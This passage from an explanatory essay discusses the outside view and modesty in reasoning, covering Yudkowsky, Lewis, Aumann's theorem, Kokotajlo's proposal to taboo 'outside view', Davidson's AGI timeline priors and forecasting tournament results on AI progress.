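Sumner was also one of the economists whom Yudkowsky trusted over the Bank of Japan. *Inadequacy and Modesty* (Yudkowsky, 2017), the first chapter of the book, begins with financial markets, where someone who notices a mispriced share can make money by trading on it. The trading corrects the price, so an amateur shouldn't expect to find such errors. Elsewhere, errors can last for decades because the people in charge gain nothing by fixing them, those who know better can't prove it to those who decide, or everyone is stuck in an arrangement that nobody can improve by changing alone. Yudkowsky thought that the Bank of Japan was creating too little money and that this was costing the country trillions of dollars. Its governors received no bonus when the economy grew. Outsiders who saw the mistake couldn't correct it, and they couldn't profit from it because share prices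 already reflected it. So he was not surprised that the bank could be wrong and that a careful reader of economics blogs could tell.

Alexander illustrated the bankers' incentives with invented numbers. A banker earns 10 points for a boom under either policy. In a collapse, the banker loses nothing under tight money, which is the respectable choice, but loses 10 points under loose money. If tight money gives a 50% chance of a boom, it is worth 5 points on average. Loose money is worth 20p − 10, where p is its probability of producing a boom, so the banker gains by choosing it only if p is above 75%. If loose money raised the chance of a boom from 50% to 70%, it would be much better for the country but worse for the banker than tight money.

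In 2013 the bank began creating far more money. Yudkowsky wrote that real output had been declining but immediately grew by 2.3%, and he took this as confirmation. Matthew Barnett checked the official data in *Noting an error in Inadequate Equilibria* (2023) and found that, apart from the global recession, output had not been falling before 2013. It grew by about 2.0% that year, with no clear change of trend afterwards, and inflation did not rise much until 2022, although the bank was aiming for 2%. Sumner responded that the policy had helped, pointing to lower unemployment and the stock market's reaction, but he thought the figure of "trillions of dollars" was excessive. Yudkowsky may have chosen the right economist, but he misread the evidence he thought had proved it, which is the kind of mistake that advocates of modesty expect amateurs to make.

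His other main example was his wife's severe winter depression, which a standard light box had not helped. He hung 130 LED bulbs in their home for about $600, and her symptoms mostly went away. He had found no published study of the idea. A single case can't show that the treatment works in general, and Yudkowsky wrote that he would be moderately surprised if it worked reliably. Lewis's rule allows such an experiment, since a person can think an idea will probably fail and still find it worth $600 to check.

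### The Snowshoes founder

Yudkowsky also thought that modesty discourages people from working out how things happen. He recounted a conversation with a start-up founder whose product he disguised as "Snowshoes". The founder said investors were only interested in companies that could return a thousand times their money, and Yudkowsky asked why he wasn't aiming for that. The founder answered that most companies in a related industry, disguised as "Flippers", were not that large, and that on the outside view he shouldn't expect his own to outgrow the average. Yudkowsky pointed out that customers used the two products for very different purposes. He asked how many users of existing Snowshoes would benefit from the improved version, but the founder thought this was too much like fantasy.

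Deluxe Flippers were just Basic Flippers sold already assembled, but they cost much more. From typical Flipper prices, the founder had concluded that Deluxe Snowshoes would be too expensive to ship and Basic ones not worth shipping. Yudkowsky asked why anyone paid so much extra for something so easy to assemble. He suggested that customers who cared about price might all buy Basic, leaving only those who didn't care to buy Deluxe, and that the price gap might not exist among people who wanted Snowshoes for something else. The founder replied that it would be very easy to make up an explanation.

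Yudkowsky drew the same lesson as in his debate with Hanson, that people who disagree about which similarities matter have to think about causes. Whether Flippers are a good guide to Snowshoes depends on who buys each product and why, and average Flipper prices don't show this. The founder's worry was still reasonable. Yudkowsky wrote that he had needed about a decade of practice to stop inventing convenient explanations. He didn't report how the company fared.

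The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Review of “Inadequate Equilibria,” by Eliezer Yudkowsky*, admired most of the book but complained that these conversations had their details removed, so the advice in them could be good or terrible. He also sided with another founder, who wanted to show an early product to users although Yudkowsky predicted they wouldn't want it. Users may react to things nobody had thought to ask about, such as being unable to create an account.

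### Aumann's agreement theorem

Some arguments for modesty use a theorem that Robert Aumann proved in 1976. He showed that two ideal reasoners cannot have common knowledge of a disagreement if they start with the same prior beliefs and update them perfectly on what they observe. Common knowledge means that each knows the other's credence, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on without end. The theorem holds because each person's credence is a clue to what that person has seen. Hanson and the economist Tyler Cowen later showed that people with the same priors can keep disagreeing only if something has gone wrong, even under several weaker assumptions.

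Lewis took an example from the work of Hal Finney, a software developer who recommended deferring to the majority on most questions. Someone flips two coins out of sight, and two people estimate the probability that both are heads. Each person learns the result of a different coin. Both coins are heads, so each person says 1/2. But anyone who had seen a tail would have said 0, so each can infer that the other saw a head, and both move to 1. Averaging their estimates would have left them at 1/2. Lewis regarded such cases as exceptions, and expected that a more exact rule would usually give a result close to the average.

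Yudkowsky accepted the theorem but denied that it requires real people to defer. Ideal reasoners agree because each follows the evidence, which includes the other's opinion. Neither moves towards the other for the sake of agreement, or ignores what they know about their own reliability. When real people with the same priors keep disagreeing, at least one has made a mistake, but the theorem doesn't identify which one. Someone with good evidence that the other person made it has no reason to meet them halfway.

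He did defer to particular people who had earned it. He and a colleague, Anna Salamon, once disagreed about how to teach people to ignore sunk costs, meaning money or effort they can no longer recover. He wanted to write a careful script for volunteers, and she wanted to improvise a session. She heard his reasons but was not persuaded. They spent about two months on the script, and it failed badly. He concluded that he was no better than she was at judging which of them was thinking more clearly, and became reluctant to disagree with her once she had heard him out. He noted that deferring to the majority would not have helped, since there were only two of them, and that outsiders would have thought he had the better record.

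Yudkowsky mainly argued against a cruder view, that people who trust their own reasoning should assume it is only as reliable as the average for everyone who trusts theirs. He compared this to dreaming. If a third of the moments when people believe they are awake occur in dreams, the same argument implies that you should now think there is a one in three chance that you are asleep. But a person who is awake has evidence that a dreamer lacks, and can use it even if dreamers misjudge their own situation. This is a good answer to anyone who would apply a base rate and ignore everything else. It is a weaker objection to Lewis, who gives extra weight to people with better information or judgement.

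### Mistakes avoided and great deeds

Yudkowsky wrote that he would take modesty very seriously if he saw its advocates "accomplishing great deeds through the strength of their diffidence". Alexander thought this was the wrong test, because modesty is meant to keep people from harming themselves, as it does whenever his father doesn't buy a time-share. He compared Yudkowsky's argument to an investment guide that recommends always buying shares, because Warren Buffett got rich that way and nobody became a billionaire by not buying them.

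Alexander's larger complaint was that Yudkowsky never dealt with how often the outside view helps. Yudkowsky advised readers to spend most of their time on the question itself and less on who is reliable, but he treated it as obvious that most people overuse the outside view, and he attributed much of that overuse to anxiety about status. Alexander replied that people who doubt an amateur's solution to a famous mathematical problem are using a rule that is usually right, whatever they feel about status. He allowed that Yudkowsky's readers were probably better reasoners than average and might suffer more from modesty than from overconfidence, but it bothered him that people who reason badly would think the same about themselves.

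In Bayesian Investor's *Book review*, Peter McCluskey thought Yudkowsky went "a bit overboard" in attacking the outside view. Yudkowsky wrote that a novel situation may have no relevantly similar cases. McCluskey contrasted this with Philip Tetlock's claim that nothing is completely unique and that the best forecasters look for comparison classes even when an event seems unique. Tetlock recommends balancing the inside and outside views, and McCluskey thought Yudkowsky treated them as opposed. McCluskey also took the complaints about reference class tennis as a sign that Yudkowsky was too confident that he understood the people he debated.

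McCluskey was "pretty sure" that Tetlock knew more about the subject than Yudkowsky, which is an argument for deferring to an expert. He admitted that he had occasionally distrusted theory altogether, the mistake Yudkowsky described, and he thought the book helped to identify areas where modesty does harm. Yudkowsky called for both theories and data, so the remaining disagreement is about how much weight to give a distant comparison when the case is new.

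None of them counted how often contrarians turn out to be right. Hanson considers himself a contrarian in many ways, and he opened his Overcoming Bias review, *Why Be Contrarian?*, by calling Yudkowsky even more of one. Lewis thought the best contrarians resemble venture capitalists, whose bold guesses succeed more often than chance but still usually fail. Yudkowsky estimated in *Living in an Inadequate World*, a later chapter of the book, that most people can substantially improve on their civilization's knowledge at most twice in a lifetime, and only with years of work. He also reported losing an even-odds $25 bet that physicists would not find the Higgs boson.

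### If the experts reject modesty

Lewis conceded that only a minority of the philosophers who study knowledge accept views like his. A modest person should presumably defer to the majority on this question too, which would mean giving up the view that modesty is right.

He offered two answers and called both incomplete. The first is that his critics may mean only that people are entitled to stand firm, not that doing so makes them more accurate. Those who care only about accuracy might disagree less. But he recognized that a modest person would also have to ask the experts whether accuracy is all that matters.

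His second answer is that many theories run into trouble when applied to themselves. Someone who gives peers only some weight, for example, will find that many of those peers think peers deserve less, and must then adjust the weight and consider the same disagreement again. People who give their peers no weight avoid this problem, but their position is much less plausible. If all the neighbours have put their bins out on Tuesday, that is surely some reason to doubt that collection is on Thursday. Lewis therefore proposed being modest about everything except the rules of modesty.

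This exception is awkward for him. He overrules the experts here because his own argument seems strong, which he tells other people they aren't entitled to do. The objection doesn't affect the calculation about the oak, however, and Lewis pointed out that the objection bears on whether anyone should believe in modesty, not on whether modesty is correct.

### Choosing whom to trust

People who defer still have to choose whom to defer to. Yudkowsky thought this was far easier than becoming an expert, just as guessing which of four runners will win a 50-kilometre race is easier than winning it. He admitted that many people who look for experts outside the mainstream end up trusting faith healers over doctors.

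Lewis considered someone in the early 1940s who wanted to know whether vastly more powerful explosives were coming. Experts on explosives would generally have said no, and physicists working on the atomic bomb would have said yes. To choose between them, one has to decide whether the question is about explosives or physics. Lewis acknowledged that this begins to look like the inside view. He suggested checking whether members of one group changed their minds after talking to the other, or what a third party with access to both had decided. The American and German governments, for example, had acted as though the physicists were right.

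Religion is a harder case. Most people believe in God, as do most philosophers of religion, but most philosophers don't. Lewis arrived at a credence of about 0.1. He discounted popular belief because people don't form it independently, and the philosophers of religion because believers may be more likely to enter the field. Yudkowsky had asked another defender of modesty why he didn't believe in God as most people do, and the man replied, "Just no." Lewis's answer is more careful, but someone could follow the same procedure with different discounts and get a very different number. Lewis warned that such adjustments give people room to reach the conclusion they already favoured.

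One commenter proposed that people who get the question itself badly wrong should lose their status as peers. Lewis worried that cranks would use this rule to dismiss everyone who corrected them. For example, someone who wrongly believed they had refuted a basic result about infinite numbers would conclude that mathematicians are fools.

Choosing whom to trust is therefore a version of the reference class problem, with groups of people in place of groups of events. This version is often easier to solve, because experts may have a record on similar questions and can change their minds when they hear each other's arguments. Yudkowsky, for example, learned to trust Salamon after a test whose result they could both see. On the questions he and Hanson debated, no group had a comparable record, so anyone looking for an expert to trust would have had to judge some of the arguments first.

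## The proposal to stop saying "outside view"

People often said they were taking the outside view when they deferred to experts, extended a trend on a graph, or found an idea too strange to believe. In *Taboo “Outside View”*, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2021) proposed that everyone stop using the phrase. On LessWrong, to taboo a word means to say what it stands for instead of using it. People normally do this for the length of a discussion, but Kokotajlo wanted the taboo to be permanent.

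Kokotajlo had earlier advised using the outside view "far more than we would naturally be inclined" in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (2019), a summary of tournament research. He changed his mind after noticing how loosely people, himself included, used the term. His post opens with a remark about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do virtually any mental task as well as a person. Someone had said that no one has ever seen AGI take off, so anyone trying to understand it must use the outside view. Kokotajlo thought this was exactly backwards, because the method works best when there are many past cases to look at.

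### The two lists

From his memory of hundreds of conversations, Kokotajlo listed things people had called the outside view and things they had called the inside view. The table puts similar items from the two lists side by side.

| Described as "outside view" | Described as "inside view" |
|---|---|
| Reference class forecasting | A detailed model of how something works |
| Extending a trend | Extending a trend, with an argument for choosing that trend |
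| Deferring to a large group, such as experts in a survey | Deferring to a few trusted people |
| Averaging several methods, with weights chosen by intuition | Using any model at all |
| Adjusting an estimate to correct for a bias | Drawing on expertise in the subject |
| Distrusting an idea because it sounds weird | Intuition after imagining the case in detail |
| A prior, sometimes based only on intuition | – |
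| Ajeya Cotra's AI timelines model | Ajeya Cotra's AI timelines model |

Cotra's model estimated when the computing power needed to train very capable AI would become affordable. Kokotajlo could see why it was on both lists, because it is an inside view compared with extending a graph of economic output and an outside view compared with deferring to Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic. He granted that each list might have a pattern, but he thought he could shuffle the items and get several other distinctions that were at least as principled.

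### Kokotajlo's complaints

Someone who hears "on the outside view, that seems unlikely" can't tell how the speaker reached that judgment. When Kokotajlo asked, some people had a reference class and a dataset, while others only meant that the idea sounded weird.

The phrase also has a good reputation, which reference class forecasting earned in experiments and tournaments. Kokotajlo thought people were using that reputation to justify their hunches and their distrust of strange ideas. In one of his examples, someone suspects that their friends expect advanced AI too soon, so they move their own estimate later to correct for the bias and call this the outside view. But they choose the size of the adjustment by intuition instead of by looking at similar past cases, and they haven't looked for biases in the other direction. Kokotajlo guessed, without counting, that only about 20% of uses of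 "outside view" involved a reference class.

Kokotajlo also objected to a method he had sometimes used himself, in which forecasters take some outside views, add inside views only if they feel like experts, and average everything with intuitive weights. He denied that this was Philip Tetlock's advice or the lesson of Tetlock's tournaments. In Kokotajlo's 2019 summary, Tetlock's best forecasters break a question into parts, start from base rates, adjust them cautiously, seek out other perspectives and combine the results. They also need judgement to combine estimates, so the two methods are more alike than he implied. The main difference is that Tetlock's forecasters start from a real frequency, while someone using the looser method may start from a feeling that the event is improbable.

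Kokotajlo wanted people to stop saying "outside view" and name their method, with terms such as "trend extrapolation", "deference" or "wild guess". He suggested "independent impression" for what someone would believe if they deferred to nobody, which is close to Lewis's credence "by my lights". After a comment from Yudkowsky, he also separated reference classes from analogies. A reference class needs a larger sample and a closer match than an analogy, which can rest on a few loosely similar cases. By that standard, Hanson's growth modes are an analogy.

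Yudkowsky predicted that people would start calling whatever they did "reference class forecasting". Kokotajlo replied that this would still be an improvement, because the term makes it natural to ask which class they are using and why it is the best one.

### Davidson's forecast

Kokotajlo gave Tom Davidson, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, as an example of someone with real reference classes. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), Davidson estimated the chance that someone would build AGI by the end of 2036. He imagined a person who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began as a field, and who has since learned only how much effort has gone into AI and that nobody has built AGI yet.

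Davidson treated each year as an attempt with the same unknown chance of success. Laplace's rule of succession, a traditional way to estimate such a chance, starts as though one success and one failure had already occurred. The rule gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2036, but it also implies that researchers in 1956 had a 50% chance of succeeding in their first year and a 91% chance within ten. Davidson thought that was far too optimistic for such an ambitious project.

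His solution was to start with one imaginary success and a larger number of imaginary failures, v. The chance of success in the first year is then 1/(1 + v). After m real years of failure, the chance of failing again the next year is (v + m)/(v + m + 1). The year after that, it is (v + m + 1)/(v + m + 2), and so on. Multiplying these fractions for n years cancels most of the terms and leaves a chance of (v + m)/(v + m + n) that every year fails. The chance of success within n years is therefore n/(v + m + n).

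Davidson counted 64 failed years and had 16 years left until the end of 2036. If the first-year chance is 1/100, v is 99 and the formula gives 16/179, or about 9%. A first-year chance of 1/300 gives about 4%, and 1/1,000 gives about 1.5%. The result depends almost entirely on the first-year chance, which Davidson chose with the help of four reference classes. The third column below shows the formula's result for each class.

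| Reference class | First-year chance | Chance of AGI by 2036 | How informative Davidson found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | 1/3,000 at the lowest, 1/50 if optimistic | 0.5% to 12% | Most |
| High-impact technologies that scientific fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100, or below 1/300 on a stricter assumption | Below 9%, or below 4% | Weakly |
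| Technologies that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Below 8% | Somewhat |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | About 6% | Least |

The best data were for mathematical conjectures, which Davidson thought were the least like AGI. For the class he considered most relevant, he listed 11 successful projects with a median completion time of 75 years. He tried to allow for the failed fields that this list leaves out, and settled on a first-year chance between 1/1,000 and 1/100, with 1/300 as his best guess.

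Counting researchers' work instead of years raised his central estimate from 4% to 8%, and counting computing power raised it to 15%. His overall estimate was about 8%, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%. He chose the weights for the different versions by intuition and said other people using the method would get different results.

One LessWrong reader, commenting on *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, an explanation of Davidson's model, objected that AI research had no clear "first trial" whose chance of success could affect that of every later trial. Davidson had argued that his starting figures mattered more than the way he modelled research. He checked this by comparing his model with one in which researchers must complete several steps in order. The two models gave very different chances for the early years, but after a few decades they agreed to within a factor of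 two.

The model left out how capable AI already was, which Davidson thought made its near-term estimates too high in 2021. AI has advanced so far since then that by December 2026 the same omission makes those estimates look too low. The forecast is still a good example of what Kokotajlo wanted, because a reader who thinks AGI resembles a mathematical conjecture can see exactly how that comparison changes the answer, although they can't use the formula to show that the comparison is the right one.

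### Replies to the proposal

Alex Altair reviewed the post on LessWrong and found it well written but too absolute. In his experience, remembering to take what he calls the outside view often improves his predictions. He thought many items on the lists were valid uses of the terms and suspected that Kokotajlo had heard some of the others only once. He pointed out that people also misuse "truth", "entropy" and "capitalism", but those concepts are still useful. In his view, a taboo is meant to help people remember why they formed a concept, not to get rid of the word. He would have advised speakers to consider a more specific term and listeners to ask what a speaker means.

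Altair also recalled that the slogan "taboo the outside view" had tended to make conversations worse. Another reviewer of *Taboo “Outside View”* had heard someone cite the post in person and said it immediately improved the discussion. A third reader had never come across the slogan. Kokotajlo called Altair's milder version "very sensible" but stood by his own. He thought they disagreed mainly about what happens in practice, and suggested a poll. He added that if "outside view" were a useful category and people agreed on what it meant, being more specific would often be a waste of time, but he doubted both conditions.

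Another commenter on *Taboo “Outside View”* agreed that calling Hanson's growth modes an outside view had made his reasoning sound stronger than it was, but kept using both "outside view" and "inside view". They thought that the methods on the outside list look for patterns, while those on the inside list look at mechanisms, and that neither kind is better in general. This distinction fits most of the items, but not deferring to a few trusted people, which is on the inside list even though it requires no knowledge of any mechanism. The distinction also removes much of the authority of "outside view", because someone who says only that they are reasoning from a pattern can't claim that the planning-fallacy studies support them.

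### Using several reference classes

David Manheim had raised a related problem in *Multitudinous outside views* (2020). Forecasters are told to start from the outside view, but there is usually more than one. Someone estimating how long Kim Jong-un will live could use the life expectancy of North Korean men, which was 68, or the ages at which his brother, father and grandfather died, which were 46, 70 and 82. A closer match would be dictators of small nuclear powers who know that Muammar Gaddafi was killed after giving up his nuclear programme, but Kim is the only member of that class. This is the same difficulty as with Alfred at the rodeo.

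Manheim is a superforecaster, a title Tetlock's project gave each year to the most accurate 2% of its volunteers. He argued that people choose reference classes using a model of the world, so a demographer and a political scientist will choose different ones. He recommended considering several models instead of looking for the single correct class.

Readers agreed but wanted to know how to weight them, a problem taw's commenters had also faced when they tried to combine reference classes. One reader offered $100 to anyone who could solve it by the end of the following year.

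Manheim replied that weights were better than nothing but that a good causal model mattered more. His example was Tesla's share price, which was about $1,800 when he wrote but had been between $200 and $1,000 for 90% of the previous year, so past prices were a poor guide. If a forecaster assumes that share prices move randomly, the useful statistic is how much they usually move, and the choice of comparison matters less. The prices of options, which are contracts to buy or sell a share later at a fixed price, already reflect the market's estimate of how much the share price will move. Manheim said he had used them in Tetlock's tournament and easily beaten superforecasters who built their own models from past prices. His method worked because traders had already done much of the forecasting, and there is no comparable market for many of the questions on which people propose competing reference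 classes.

### What forecasting tournaments found

The best tournament evidence for using base rates comes from the Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock ran with the psychologist Barbara Mellers. It won a contest, held by a US intelligence research agency from 2011 to 2015, in which forecasters answered hundreds of questions about world events, most of them less than a year away. The project randomly assigned some volunteers to about an hour of training, which improved their accuracy scores by 6% to 11%. The training covered biases and combining opinions as well as base rates, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of base rates.

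The trained forecasters could also label the reasoning behind their predictions. Using comparison classes was the only labelled principle associated with significantly better accuracy. Kokotajlo suggested this might be partly because questions with a good reference class are easier. He also noted the tournament provided no direct evidence about forecasting advanced AI, although he thought the skills were probably general.

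A later tournament did include AI. Between June and October 2022, 169 superforecasters and specialists forecast risks from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. The organizers rewarded both accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. By mid-2025, the answers to 38 of the 172 questions were known. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to the AI results that occurred.

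| AI result | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (questions on many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters more so. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 review of the field, describes a similar result from an experiment that the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023. Superforecasters on the platform Hypermind underestimated progress on AI tests by the widest margin. Machine learning researchers were better calibrated by the second year, but the superforecasters still predicted too little progress.

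The specialists were less accurate than the superforecasters on climate technology. They also expected more progress there, but both groups expected far too much. For example, machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million and the specialists' was 0.60 million. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

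These results compare groups of people, not methods, so they can't show that base rates caused the superforecasters' errors on AI. The four AI results are also closely related, since fast progress in language models would raise all of them. The institute compared methods more directly by testing two simple formulas, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Individual forecasters failed to beat either. The formulas did well partly because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that changed slowly. The median forecast of the whole group was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still did not beat extending the trend.

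Kokotajlo's list of methods called "the outside view" includes extending a trend, averaging several estimates and looking up a base rate. Anyone who asks how well "the outside view" did in the tournament therefore has to say which of these they mean. This supports his case for more specific terms.

The institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on these questions and their estimates of long-term risk. More answers will be known in 2030. One question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a probability of 1%, and specialists gave it 9%.

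### Uses of the terms in 2025 and 2026

The terms remained in use on LessWrong. *You Are Moving Out Of Your Reference Class* (August 2025) used "outside view" in its original sense and mentioned the "sport" of reference class tennis. It argued that AI was making the base rates for people's own projects obsolete. Someone designing a programming language alone, for example, should no longer compare themselves with earlier solo designers, because AI gives them the equivalent of a team of engineers. The project can still fail completely, but the best possible result is much better, so people should be more ambitious.

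A mathematician replied that AI tools made their work at most 1.25 times faster, and asked for examples of people who had achieved much larger speedups. The request was reasonable, because the post gave good reasons to doubt the old base rates but no record of how projects in the new class had turned out. In Kokotajlo's terms, the comparison with a team of engineers was an analogy.

Posts arguing about AI still linked to his *Taboo “Outside View”* in 2026. *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* did so in January and *P(doom) is a Dumb Meme* in June. In May, *If AI is normal technology, history is not reassuring* linked to Manheim's post on using several outside views.
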